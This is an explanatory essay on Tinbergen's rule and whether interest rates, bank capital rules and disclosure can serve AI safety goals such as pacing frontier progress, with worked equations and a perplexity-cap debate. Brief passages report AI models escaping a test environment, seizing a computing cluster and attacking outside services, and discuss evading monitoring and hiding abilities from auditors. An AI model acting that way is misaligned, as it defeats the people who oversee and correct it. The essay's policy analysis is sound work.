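# Tinbergen's rule and the use of financial tools for AI safety goals

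## Tinbergen's rule and the financial tools proposed for AI

Tinbergen's rule is the economic policy principle that a government needs at least as many independent tools as it has independent goals to reach those goals exactly. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen set out the idea in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952). Economists use it mostly to argue about what central banks should take on. The rapid growth of spending on artificial intelligence has given it a new application.

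The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), sets a short-term interest rate to hold inflation near 2 percent, and in late 2026 traders expect it to raise that rate, partly because of AI. In the Fed's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee*, staff put inflation at 4.1 percent in May 2026 and attributed some of it to demand from building AI data centres, along with tariffs and energy costs. Duprey (2026), in *The Fed Just Said AI May Be a Major Threat*, reported a November speech on the same theme by John Williams, president of the New York Fed, and added that higher borrowing costs could force AI companies to cut their capital spending. Duprey sees that as a danger to growth, but someone who fears what advanced AI systems may become able to do could see it as a benefit and ask the Fed to raise the rate a little further for that reason.

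That would be a new use of the rate. Williams was talking about prices. In Europe, Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026) reported a warning from Cornelia Holthausen of the European Central Bank, who was concerned about the stability of the financial system. Protecting people from AI systems themselves is a separate goal, and Tinbergen's rule is a way to think about what happens when a government adds a separate goal to a tool it already uses for something else.

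### The rule in words

Tinbergen became the first director of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau in 1945 and shared the first Nobel Memorial Prize in economics in 1969. He started from the results a government wants and solved for the policy that would produce them, whereas most economic models of his time took a policy as given and calculated its results. To do this, he sorted economic quantities into targets, which a policymaker wants to bring to a chosen value (such as 2 percent inflation), and instruments, which a policymaker sets directly (such as an interest rate or a tax). In the journal *Econometrica*, he stated the condition for success by comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns.

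A shower illustrates the rule. Someone who wants a certain water temperature and a certain strength of flow can get both with a hot tap and a cold tap, even though each tap changes both. If the cold tap jams half open, the hot tap can still get either the temperature or the strength right, but both only by luck. A second hot tap would not help, because it does the same thing as the first. Two tools are "independent" under the rule only if they affect the goals in different proportions.

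One instrument can sometimes serve two goals. If a shower is too hot and too strong, closing the hot tap a little improves both. The Reserve Bank of Australia staff paper *Monetary Policy Objectives* includes this exception in its statement of the rule, saying that a central bank with one instrument can achieve at most one objective unless several happen to align. Late 2026 may be such a moment for the Fed, because inflation is above target, AI building is one cause, and a higher rate restrains both, however weakly. But the alignment could end. Duprey notes that the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, is trying to determine whether AI will eventually permit lower rates by making businesses more productive. If it did, the inflation goal would call for lower rates at a time when AI systems were more capable than ever, while anyone using the rate to slow AI for safety would want higher ones.

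Economists sometimes disagree about how many tools a central bank has. Philip Turner, in The Jordan Times' *Central banking with a straight face* (2021), gives the Fed four goals: stable prices, maximum employment, moderate long-term interest rates and a stable financial system. Before the 2008 financial crisis, most major central banks had a single monetary tool, the overnight interest rate. Turner treats the large-scale asset purchases and lending programmes that followed as new instruments that helped make up the shortage of tools. The Australian paper counts bond purchases and the short-term rate as one instrument, since both work by moving interest rates and, through them, total demand. The same dispute applies to lists of financial tools for AI. If all the tools on a list work by raising financing costs for the same companies, they may count as fewer instruments than the list suggests.

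### Three tools and their path to an AI developer

The three financial tools considered here are the policy rate, bank capital requirements and disclosure rules. Governments and central banks created each for a purpose unrelated to AI safety. To improve AI safety, each must influence a series of other people's decisions before it affects a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

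**The policy rate** is the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets. In the United States, the Fed sets a range for the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight, and keeps the rate within that range mainly through the interest it pays banks on money they hold at the Fed. Rates on mortgages, business loans and bonds tend to follow. When credit costs more, households and companies buy less, and sellers facing weaker demand raise their prices more slowly. CSIS's *The Greenspan Lesson for the AI Race* gives the textbook rule: lower the rate when unemployment is high and inflation is falling, and raise it when unemployment is low and inflation is rising. A higher rate could affect a frontier developer by raising its cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require for funding a project, which would make some planned data centres look unprofitable. With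 fewer data centres, the developer would have less compute (the computing power used to train, study and run AI models), so it would train fewer large models and run fewer experiments. Data centres also affect interest rates. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates* (2026), investment in them is pushing rates up, but a fall in housing investment is offsetting that pressure for now.

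**A capital requirement** limits how far a bank can rely on borrowed money. Banks fund their loans partly with deposits and other debt, and partly with money from shareholders, who take the first losses when borrowers fail to pay. The requirement sets the minimum amount of shareholders' money as a share of the bank's risk-weighted lending. Each loan counts at a percentage, its risk weight, that is higher for riskier loans. If the requirement is 10 percent, a bank that lends $100 million to a company building data centres needs $10 million of shareholders' money behind the loan at a risk weight of 100 percent, and $15 million at 150 percent. Shareholders generally expect a higher return than depositors do, so a higher risk weight gives the bank a reason to charge the builder more or lend it less. The Basel Committee, a body of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed the first international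 standard in 1988 to make banks better able to survive losses. To affect AI, a supervisor would raise the risk weight on data-centre loans so that developers end up paying more for compute. This would not work where the money comes from other sources, such as bond investors, private funds or the developer's own revenue. Turner discusses the reverse case, in which regulators lower the risk weights on assets that a government favours, and asks for explicit arrangements with the government when they do so.

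**A disclosure rule** requires companies to publish information for investors. The US Congress passed the founding statutes in 1933 and 1934, after the stock market crash of 1929, so that investors would know what they were buying. A company with publicly traded shares has to publish its accounts, describe its main risks and report certain major events, and misleading investors can lead to penalties and lawsuits. An AI version might require a developer to report the results of safety tests, or incidents in which a system acted outside its operators' control. Investors worried by these reports would sell their shares or demand a higher return, which would give managers a reason to fix problems beforehand. In principle, disclosure is more targeted than an interest rate because it raises the cost of capital for careless developers but not for careful ones. It works only if investors expect the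 danger to cost them money, so disclosing a harm that would fall mostly on the public might not change the share price.

Much of the current worry about missing information is about who is lending to whom. Gomes (2026), in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, sees complexity and financial innovation as the Fed's new challenge. BusinessWorld's *Fed minutes show officials grappling with policy split* reported that some officials in January 2026 were uneasy about the role of "opaque private markets" in AI investment. Better reporting of loans would help supervisors see who loses money if AI companies default, but it would give them very little information about what a model can do.

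### Why anyone would want to slow or steer AI

The goal is to reduce capability risk, the chance of severe harm from what advanced AI systems can do. The harm could come from misuse, such as someone using a model to prepare a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or from loss of human control, if a system pursued goals its operators did not choose and they could not stop it. Slowing AI is supposed to allow more time for safety research, testing, defences and law. Steering AI tries to change what developers do without changing the overall pace, for instance by getting them to test models more before release.

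In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, the blogger felipecalerof names three situations that might justify a slowdown: substantial evidence of catastrophic risk, social instability from mass unemployment, and a "software intelligence explosion" in which progress outruns society's ability to adapt. The post argues for moving slowly through a critical window, the range of capability in which work to reduce risk achieves the most. felipecalerof argues that a pause that comes too early stops progress at a point where that work achieves little, and also prevents people from learning where the window lies. The author therefore prefers a tool that a government can tighten or loosen as evidence arrives. felipecalerof is unsure whether a slowdown is or ever will be desirable, and many people who expect large benefits from AI would go further and call delay itself a harm.

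The policy rate is fairly easy to adjust, since the Fed's rate-setting committee has eight scheduled meetings a year and can change the rate at any of them. But the post's criteria also require a lever to act where the risk arises, and the rate does this badly. For catastrophic risks, felipecalerof recommends a cap on the compute that AI companies devote to internal research and development, a progressive tax below the cap, and a further limit on single training runs. He or she considers even a moratorium on data centres unattractive by itself. An interest rate affects data centres less directly than a moratorium does, and it also affects many other things.

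### The two positions

One position is that financial tools are too blunt for this goal, meaning that they move their intended target little compared with everything else they move. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers*, quotes Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, who considers AI-related demand "largely beyond the Fed's reach". Donovan thinks the Fed would have to bring the parts of the economy that do respond close to recession to offset that demand. Lichtenberg takes those parts to mean people with mortgages, car loans and card debts, and small businesses that borrow to pay their staff. In Marketplace's *The AI boom has handed the Fed an inflation problem* (2026), the former Fed governor Randy Kroszner doubts that raising rates by an extra half a percentage point would slow AI investment. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom doesn’t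 answer to the Fed*, observes that the AI giants have kept borrowing as rates rose. None of these sources measures the effect of interest rates. The AI giants, for example, might have borrowed even more if rates had not risen. All three sources are also about spending, which is several steps removed from safety.

People who hold this position can also cite the Australian paper, which warns that additional objectives may compromise a central bank's independence and interfere with price stability. The paper would leave decisions with large distributional consequences to the government or another independent body. Central banks may also already be using the interest rate for too many goals. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s Cook Says AI Productivity Boom May Call for Broader Policy Toolkit*, if AI reduces the demand for workers while productivity is strong, pursuing the Fed's employment goal through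 rate cuts alone could overheat the economy.

Defenders of the financial tools argue that an imperfect tool is better than none while AI law lags behind the technology. They can accept Tinbergen's rule, which is about reaching every target exactly. A government that cannot do so may still prefer to miss its inflation target slightly if this reduces a graver danger enough to be worthwhile. Economics offers some precedent. The Australian paper cites a 2021 model by Chen and colleagues in which emissions from production lower productivity, and it may be best for the central bank to consider them when it sets its rate. It also cites a 2012 model by Michael Woodford in which the bank should respond to the risk of a financial crisis. Capability risk is similar to both in one way, since a developer bears only part of the risk it creates. The financial tools also already have staff, data and legal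 powers behind them, whereas a new law has to be written, passed and put into force.

The precedent is weaker than it first appears, because according to the same paper, another tool can often deal with such problems more effectively. Woodford himself argued that separate financial-stability instruments should give better results than relying on monetary policy alone. A defender of the stopgap can accept this and reply that the better tool for AI is not ready. The remaining questions are mostly factual ones about how much the financial tool would improve safety, who would pay for it, and how long a better tool would take. The stopgap also raises a political question. Turner warned that the success of central banks' newer tools had led the public to expect them to achieve many new objectives, and a legislature that believed the Fed was taking care of AI might feel less need to act.

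### Steps for judging a proposal

A person who has to judge a proposal to use one of these tools can take the questions in the following order.

1. State the goal as a target, with a quantity that someone can measure. "Safer AI" could mean less compute for the largest training runs, fewer serious incidents or more months of testing, and a tool that helps with one may do nothing for another.
2. Count the goals and the tools. The count has to include the goals that the tool already serves, and tools that work in the same proportions count once.
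3. Estimate what the tool would do to the target, following the chain link by link and looking for places where developers can get round it.
4. Check for harm to safety itself. A developer that is short of money might cut its safety team before it cuts its next training run.
5. Compare the tool with a targeted AI rule, meaning one that acts on AI development or deployment directly, such as a licence, a compute limit or a required safety test.
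6. If the targeted rule is better but does not exist yet, decide whether to use the financial tool in the meantime, at what strength, and what would end its use.

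## Stating the AI safety goal as something that can be measured

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, concluded that "pacing" was vague enough to cover many policies. "AI safety" is at least as vague. Someone who wants higher interest rates for the sake of AI safety could have any of four quantities in mind.

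### Four targets that go by the name of AI safety

A policymaker could aim to delay the arrival of a specific AI capability, such as helping people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and measure success by how many months later than forecast it arrives. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify such capabilities in advance.

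The goal could be stated as **the chance of catastrophe** over a given period. This is what most people who worry about AI care about, but nobody can observe it. Estimates rest on judgement, and IFP calls the risks plausible but hard to evaluate with existing evidence.

The goal could be stated as **the share of effort spent on safety**, measured in money, staff or compute. IFP would define pacing partly in these terms. Once a developer crossed a risk threshold, incentives would shift its resources from the most dangerous research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. IFP adds that capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today, so a policy could raise this share without delaying anything.

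One AI safety goal is to secure models against theft and misuse. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A hired team of attackers could test whether the weights can be stolen, and a developer could count how often attempts at misuse succeed.

### Why slower progress is only an intermediate target

Monetary economists distinguish a central bank's final goals, such as low inflation, from the intermediate targets it uses to guide its decisions. Those decisions take a year or more to affect inflation fully, so in the 1970s and 1980s many banks targeted a variable that responded sooner, usually the growth of the money supply, and expected inflation to follow it. They also used indicators, such as surveys of expected prices, as information but did not try to bring them to a particular value.

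In AI policy, a lower chance of catastrophe is the final goal and slower progress is an intermediate target. Delaying a dangerous model from 2028 to 2029 makes people safer only if they use the extra year well. The delay may help very little if developers spend it improving training methods that they will all apply at once in 2029. Benchmark scores are indicators, but they also become targets if a rule requires developers to stay below a certain score.

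### Risk from time and risk from advances

Whether delay reduces danger also depends on where the danger comes from. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk, which grows with the time spent in a dangerous situation, from step risk, which comes from making a particular transition. A town in an earthquake zone faces state risk because each year adds to its exposure. Bostrom illustrates step risk with a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

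AI development involves both. Every month adds some risk while criminals can use current models for cyberattacks and defences are unfinished. Building a more capable system adds a separate risk. IFP describes an incident in July 2026 in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside services. Waiting an extra six months to build those models would not by itself have made them better behaved.

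The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), used a growth model to study how the speed of growth affects the total risk of catastrophe. When danger depends on the level of technology, faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous level, so it can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens even if it raises near-term risk. This result depends on society becoming willing to pay for enough safety as it grows richer. It weakens when the advances themselves are dangerous, especially if hurried advances are more dangerous than careful ones.

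An invented example shows how much the extra time has to reduce risk. Suppose that moving from today's models to a much more capable generation adds 0.10 of cumulative hazard however long the move takes, and that each month it takes adds another 0.005. Cumulative hazard is a running total of risk. If the total is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), which is close to H when H is small.

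| | 18 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard from the advance | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hazard from time | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Total | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 17% | 24% |

Doubling the 18 months raises the total hazard from 0.19 to 0.28 unless people use the extra time to reduce it. To get back to 0.19, they have to cut the total by about a third. If they reduced only the monthly hazard, they would have to halve it, and if they reduced only the hazard of the advance, they would have to cut it by nine-tenths. An interest rate can lengthen the 18 months, but it does not produce any of these reductions.

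The example favours speed by assuming that the monthly hazard stops when the new generation arrives. That could happen if the new systems gave defenders a lasting advantage. If the hazard continued at 0.005 a month, the fast path would also reach 0.28 by month 36, and the delay would have added no risk. If it rose to 0.01, the fast path would reach 0.37 by then, and the slow path would be safer even if nobody had used the extra time. Advocates of delay and of speed can therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the policy, because they expect different hazards after the table's last row.

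### Compute, task length and capability indices

A policymaker who chooses a date as the target needs a way to tell when the capability has arrived. Compute is the easiest measure to use, since a developer can count the operations in a training run, but a given amount produces a more capable model every year. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year, so a compute limit left unrevised for two years would permit the equivalent of nine times as much. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech), in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), reported a disclosure from Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer. Compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, as Anthropic maintains,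 and it is the one that financing costs affect most directly, but it is a poor measure of what a particular model can do.

The evaluation group METR measures something closer to ability. Its time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours in March 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few very long tasks to be more precise. IFP puts the doubling time of these horizons at roughly seven months, so the interval covered about two years of progress and was too wide to show whether a policy had delayed anything by six months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant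 to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Test tasks are also tidier than real ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Either series could track change over time, but a threshold of "one week" would mean very different things in the two.

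A capability index combines many tests to work around the shortage of hard tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a widely used one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together, so it can place models that took different tests on one scale. Anthropic runs its own version with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to a set of online notes titled *Epoch AI*.

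Measures of AI progress disagree about whether it has sped up. IFP reported that Anthropic's index showed a new, faster trend with its Mythos models, while Epoch's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, finds an acceleration in the public scores by looking at each company separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, so the industry's leading edge sped up only once. Anyone setting a target for "the pace of the frontier" would have to specify whether it means the best model from any company or the progress of each company.

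### The proposal to pace AI by perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure. Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In later training, much of it reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and adjusts according to how well it did. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining. To calculate it, a tester gives the model unseen text, notes the probability p that the model assigned to each successive piece, and takes the average of −ln p. This average is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and e raised to that power is the perplexity. A lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between four equally likely continuations.

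Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use this number to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with developers demonstrating sufficient safeguards before they pass each threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, objected that the plan meant no limits at all, presumably because the limits would keep moving.

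Perplexity is a practical measure because it does not run out of hard questions and can show a change clearly. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, says it has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

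The meaning of the change is less clear. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the acceleration is OpenAI catching up. The capability indices do not show the same break. METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch is that models differ in how well they use additional output, the Swedish site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

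Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The most concrete is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. According to figures from Phoenix Tech, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3. A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and let the more capable o3 through. The second drawback is that a developer could easily worsen its loss figure without weakening the model. The third is that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning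 environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a cap would leave untouched, using 19 reasoning models whose weights are public. Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and its perplexity before later training. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same ratio held at the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, and a cap would give companies a reason to put more effort into whatever it didn't restrict, so the true slowdown could be smaller.

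Slowing to half speed would still be a large effect, so some critics of the measure support the proposal. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, would welcome the proposal if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could then advance suddenly when somebody relaxed or broke the limit. They would prefer to restrict work on those methods too.

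Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. Research acceleration is close to the danger that concerns Kaplan most, AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. It is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

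### Goodhart's law

Kaplan's objection about cheating has a long history in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, British officials believed they had found a stable statistical relationship between the money supply, incomes and interest rates, but it broke down soon after they began to rely on it. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, concluded in a 1975 paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Another example came in the early 1980s, when the British government set targets for a broad measure of money, and money growth overshot them while inflation fell.

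The evidence for trusting perplexity comes from a period when every developer was trying to lower it. Under a cap, a developer would want a capable model with a high perplexity, and nobody has tested how well the measure works when developers have that aim. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but catching subtler ones might require reading the training code and data, and briefly retraining the model to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

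The same law applies to the other targets. If investors rewarded companies for the share of their budgets spent on safety, managers would have a reason to relabel ordinary engineering as safety work.

### A test for a target statement

A usable target statement specifies a quantity, its starting value, the value to reach, a deadline, and someone independent of the developer to measure it. It also explains why reaching that value should reduce the danger. A sceptical reader should then ask how a company could reach the value without reducing the danger, and look for a second measurement that would reveal this.

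"Monetary policy should take account of AI risk and keep progress to a safe pace" is a bad formulation of the goal. No result could count as a failure, because the formulation specifies neither a safe pace nor the current one.

A better statement of the goal, with invented thresholds, is: "For at least ten months, no developer's model should score ten points above today's best on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An outside evaluator will test unreleased models as well as released ones. Before the ten months end, every frontier developer will pass an independent test of whether attackers can steal its model weights." On Epoch's trend, the leading models gain 16.6 points a year, so without new policy they would gain ten points in about seven months. Anyone proposing to use an interest rate for this goal would have to show that it could add three more months, and would probably need another tool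 to get the weights secured.

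## Counting goals and tools, with a worked example

The goal statement above contains two targets, a ten-month delay and secure model weights. If the Fed adopted it, the Fed would have these two targets in addition to those the policy rate already serves. Tinbergen's rule treats a list of targets like this as a set of equations.

### The rule as a set of equations

Economists usually write the rule in a linear form, in which doubling the setting of a tool doubles its effect:

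y = Ax

Here y is the list of changes the policymaker wants in the targets, x is the list of instrument settings, and A is a table, or matrix, of effects with a row for each target and a column for each instrument. The change in one target is the sum of the effects in its row, each multiplied by the setting of its instrument.

A policymaker can solve these equations for any choice of targets only if the rows are independent, meaning that no row is a sum of fixed multiples of the others. With two targets, neither row may be a multiple of the other. If the row for AI compute were exactly four times the row for inflation, compute growth would always fall by four times as much as inflation, whatever the settings, and the government could not achieve any other combination.

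A table with more rows than columns always fails this test, but one with enough columns can fail it too, so Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011), in *The theory of economic policy*, give linear independence as the full condition. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, calls a plan inconsistent if no settings reach all the targets, and indeterminate if many settings do. If a plan is indeterminate, the government has to say more exactly what it wants.

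### One tool and two targets

All the numbers in this example are invented. Inflation is 3 percent and the central bank wants 2. The compute used by frontier developers is growing by 100 percent a year and the government wants 60. Each percentage point on the policy rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points and compute growth by 2 points. If r is the rise in the rate, then:

inflation = 3 − 0.5r

compute growth = 100 − 2r

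Getting inflation to 2 percent takes a rise of 2 points, which leaves compute growing by 96 percent. Getting compute growth down to 60 percent takes a rise of 20 points, which pushes inflation to minus 7 percent. US consumer prices fell at roughly that pace in the Great Depression, dropping by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933.

With the rate alone, the government can reach only the combinations that satisfy a single equation:

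compute growth = 88 + 4 × inflation

With inflation of 2, compute growth of 96 satisfies it, but no choice of r will make compute growth of 60 satisfy it.

*Target Controllability and Time Consistency* (Yuan and Miller, 2013) proves a condition of this kind for a standard model of monetary policy, in which a central bank has one instrument and targets for both inflation and output. The bank can meet both targets in the long run only if they fit the model's long-run relationship between inflation and output. If the output target is too ambitious, average inflation permanently misses its target. Earlier economists had blamed this persistent miss on central banks' temptation to break their promises. Yuan and Miller attribute it to the shortage of instruments, and in their model it disappears once the government gives the bank a more modest output target. By the same logic, a government could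 ask its central bank for compute growth of 96 percent without weakening inflation control, but the bank was going to deliver that growth anyway.

### Adding a rule aimed at AI

Suppose the government also introduces a targeted AI rule, such as a compute limit that it can tighten one unit at a time. Each unit lowers compute growth by 10 points. It also lowers inflation by 0.1 points, because developers who build fewer data centres buy less electricity and equipment.

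| | One point on the policy rate | One unit of the AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in inflation | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cut in compute growth | 2 | 10 |

The government wants to cut inflation by 1 point and compute growth by 40. With s for the units of the AI rule, the equations are:

0.5r + 0.1s = 1

2r + 10s = 40

The first equation gives r = 2 − 0.2s. Putting that into the second gives 4 + 9.6s = 40, so s = 3.75 and r = 1.25. A rate rise of 1.25 points and 3.75 units of the AI rule meet both targets exactly.

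The solution accounts for each tool's effect on both targets. The AI rule takes 0.375 points off inflation as a side effect, so the central bank can raise its rate by less than the 2 points it would otherwise need. Tinbergen's rule does not require each tool to affect only one target, and tools rarely do in real economies, though politicians often picture taxes as the tool for the budget and interest rates as the tool for prices.

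### Adding a second financial tool instead

Now suppose the government has no AI rule and instead uses a second financial tool, such as a higher capital requirement on all bank lending. Each unit of this tool lowers inflation by 0.24 points and compute growth by 1 point. The government still has two tools for two targets, but hitting both requires a rate cut of 430 points and 900 units of the second tool.

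No government could do this, because the two tools affect inflation and compute growth in almost the same proportion. The policy rate takes 4 points off compute growth for every point it takes off inflation, and the second tool takes off about 4.2. Only that small difference lets the government slow compute without lowering inflation, so it would have to push one tool extremely hard and run the other in reverse to cancel nearly all of the effect on inflation.

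For two tools and two targets, the determinant measures how different the tools are. It is the product of the two effects on one diagonal of the table minus the product of the other two. For the policy rate and the AI rule, this is 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 4.8. For the two financial tools, it is 0.5 × 1 − 0.24 × 2 = 0.02. Solving the equations involves dividing by the determinant, so a value near zero produces huge settings, and a value of exactly zero means the tools are not independent.

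Small errors in estimating a tool's effect can also cause large errors in the outcome. Suppose the government carries out its plan, but the second tool lowers inflation by 0.25 points per unit, not 0.24. Compute growth reaches 60, but inflation falls to minus 7 percent, just as it did with the rate alone. If the true figure were 0.26, the correct policy would have been a rate *rise* of 470 points and minus 900 units of the second tool. With the AI rule, an error of the same size in the estimated effect on inflation would have left inflation at 1.96 percent.

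Counting the tools in a real proposal therefore requires comparing these ratios. A higher risk weight on data-centre loans alone might have a very different ratio from the policy rate, because it would not apply to mortgages or most business loans. A disclosure rule might have almost no effect on inflation, which would make it clearly independent, but it could still be too weak to use. If one unit of disclosure lowered compute growth by 0.1 points and did not affect inflation, the government would need 360 units of it on top of the 2-point rate rise.

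### Choosing a compromise when there are too few tools

A government that has only the policy rate must still choose a level for it. Henri Theil, a Dutch econometrician, worked out how to do this in the 1950s and 1960s. As Acocella and colleagues explain, Theil replaced fixed targets with a loss function, a formula that scores how bad each outcome is, and had the policymaker seek the lowest score. This method always gives an answer, even with fewer instruments than targets.

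A common version squares the miss on each target, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. In the example, the loss is:

(inflation − 2)² + w × (compute growth − 60)²

The weight w measures how much the government cares about compute growth relative to inflation. If missing the inflation target by 1 point is as bad as missing the compute target by 10 points, w is 0.01. The best rate rise is then about 4.5 points, which misses both targets, leaving inflation at 0.8 percent and compute growth at 91 percent.

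| A 1-point miss on inflation is as bad as | Rate rise | Inflation | Compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| any miss on compute (only inflation matters) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 96 |
| a 20-point miss on compute | 2.7 | 1.7 | 95 |
| a 10-point miss on compute | 4.5 | 0.8 | 91 |
| a 5-point miss on compute | 9.0 | −1.5 | 82 |
| no miss on compute (only compute matters) | 20.0 | −7.0 | 60 |

The table contains the best formal argument for using a blunt tool. When inflation is exactly on target, a small enough rate increase does less harm on inflation than good on compute, because the harm depends on the square of the miss. If the government gives compute growth any weight, the best rate is therefore at least slightly above the one that suits inflation. Someone who accepts the equations and the goal can't reply that the central bank should ignore AI.

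But the argument supports only a small extra rise in the rate. Raising it by 2.2 points instead of 2 would lower inflation to 1.9 percent and compute growth from 96 to 95.6. To get compute growth down to 82, the government would have to accept falling prices. How far to raise the rate depends on w, which is a value judgement that can't be derived from the algebra, and on the rate's effect on compute, which is set to 2 here only for illustration.

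### Mundell's assignment principle

A government can use Tinbergen's rule to check whether a solution exists, but the rule doesn't explain how separate authorities can reach it when each adjusts its own tool in response to what it sees. Mundell (1962) addressed that problem in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, written while he was an economist at the International Monetary Fund.

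Mundell considered a country with a fixed exchange rate and two goals: full employment without inflation, and a balance between money entering and leaving the country. Its tools were the interest rate and the government budget. Both can reduce spending at home, and so imports, but a higher interest rate also attracts money from foreign investors. The interest rate therefore has a larger effect on international payments, relative to its effect on employment, than the budget has.

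Suppose the country has full employment but is losing money abroad. If the treasury raises taxes to fix this, people buy fewer imports and unemployment rises. The central bank then lowers its rate to restore employment, investors move their money to countries with higher returns, and the deficit comes back larger and grows with each further round. If the two authorities swap jobs, the central bank raises its rate to attract money, the treasury cuts taxes to restore employment, and the deficit shrinks with every round. Mundell concluded that governments should pair each policy with the objective on which it has the most relative influence, as measured by these ratios.

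The invented example behaves in the same way. Suppose the central bank looks only at inflation and an AI regulator looks only at compute growth. The bank raises its rate by 2 points, and the regulator responds with 3.6 units of the AI rule. Inflation is now slightly too low, so the bank cuts its increase to 1.28 points, and the regulator moves to 3.74 units. They are already close to the solution of 1.25 and 3.75, and neither needed to know the other's equation.

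If the central bank and the regulator swap jobs, the same two tools that solved the problem make it 25 times worse in each round. The central bank raises its rate by 20 points to bring compute growth down to 60, and inflation falls to minus 7. The regulator, now responsible for inflation, can raise it by 9 points only by loosening the AI rule by 90 units, which amounts to a huge subsidy for compute. The bank's next move would then bring its total rise to 470 points.

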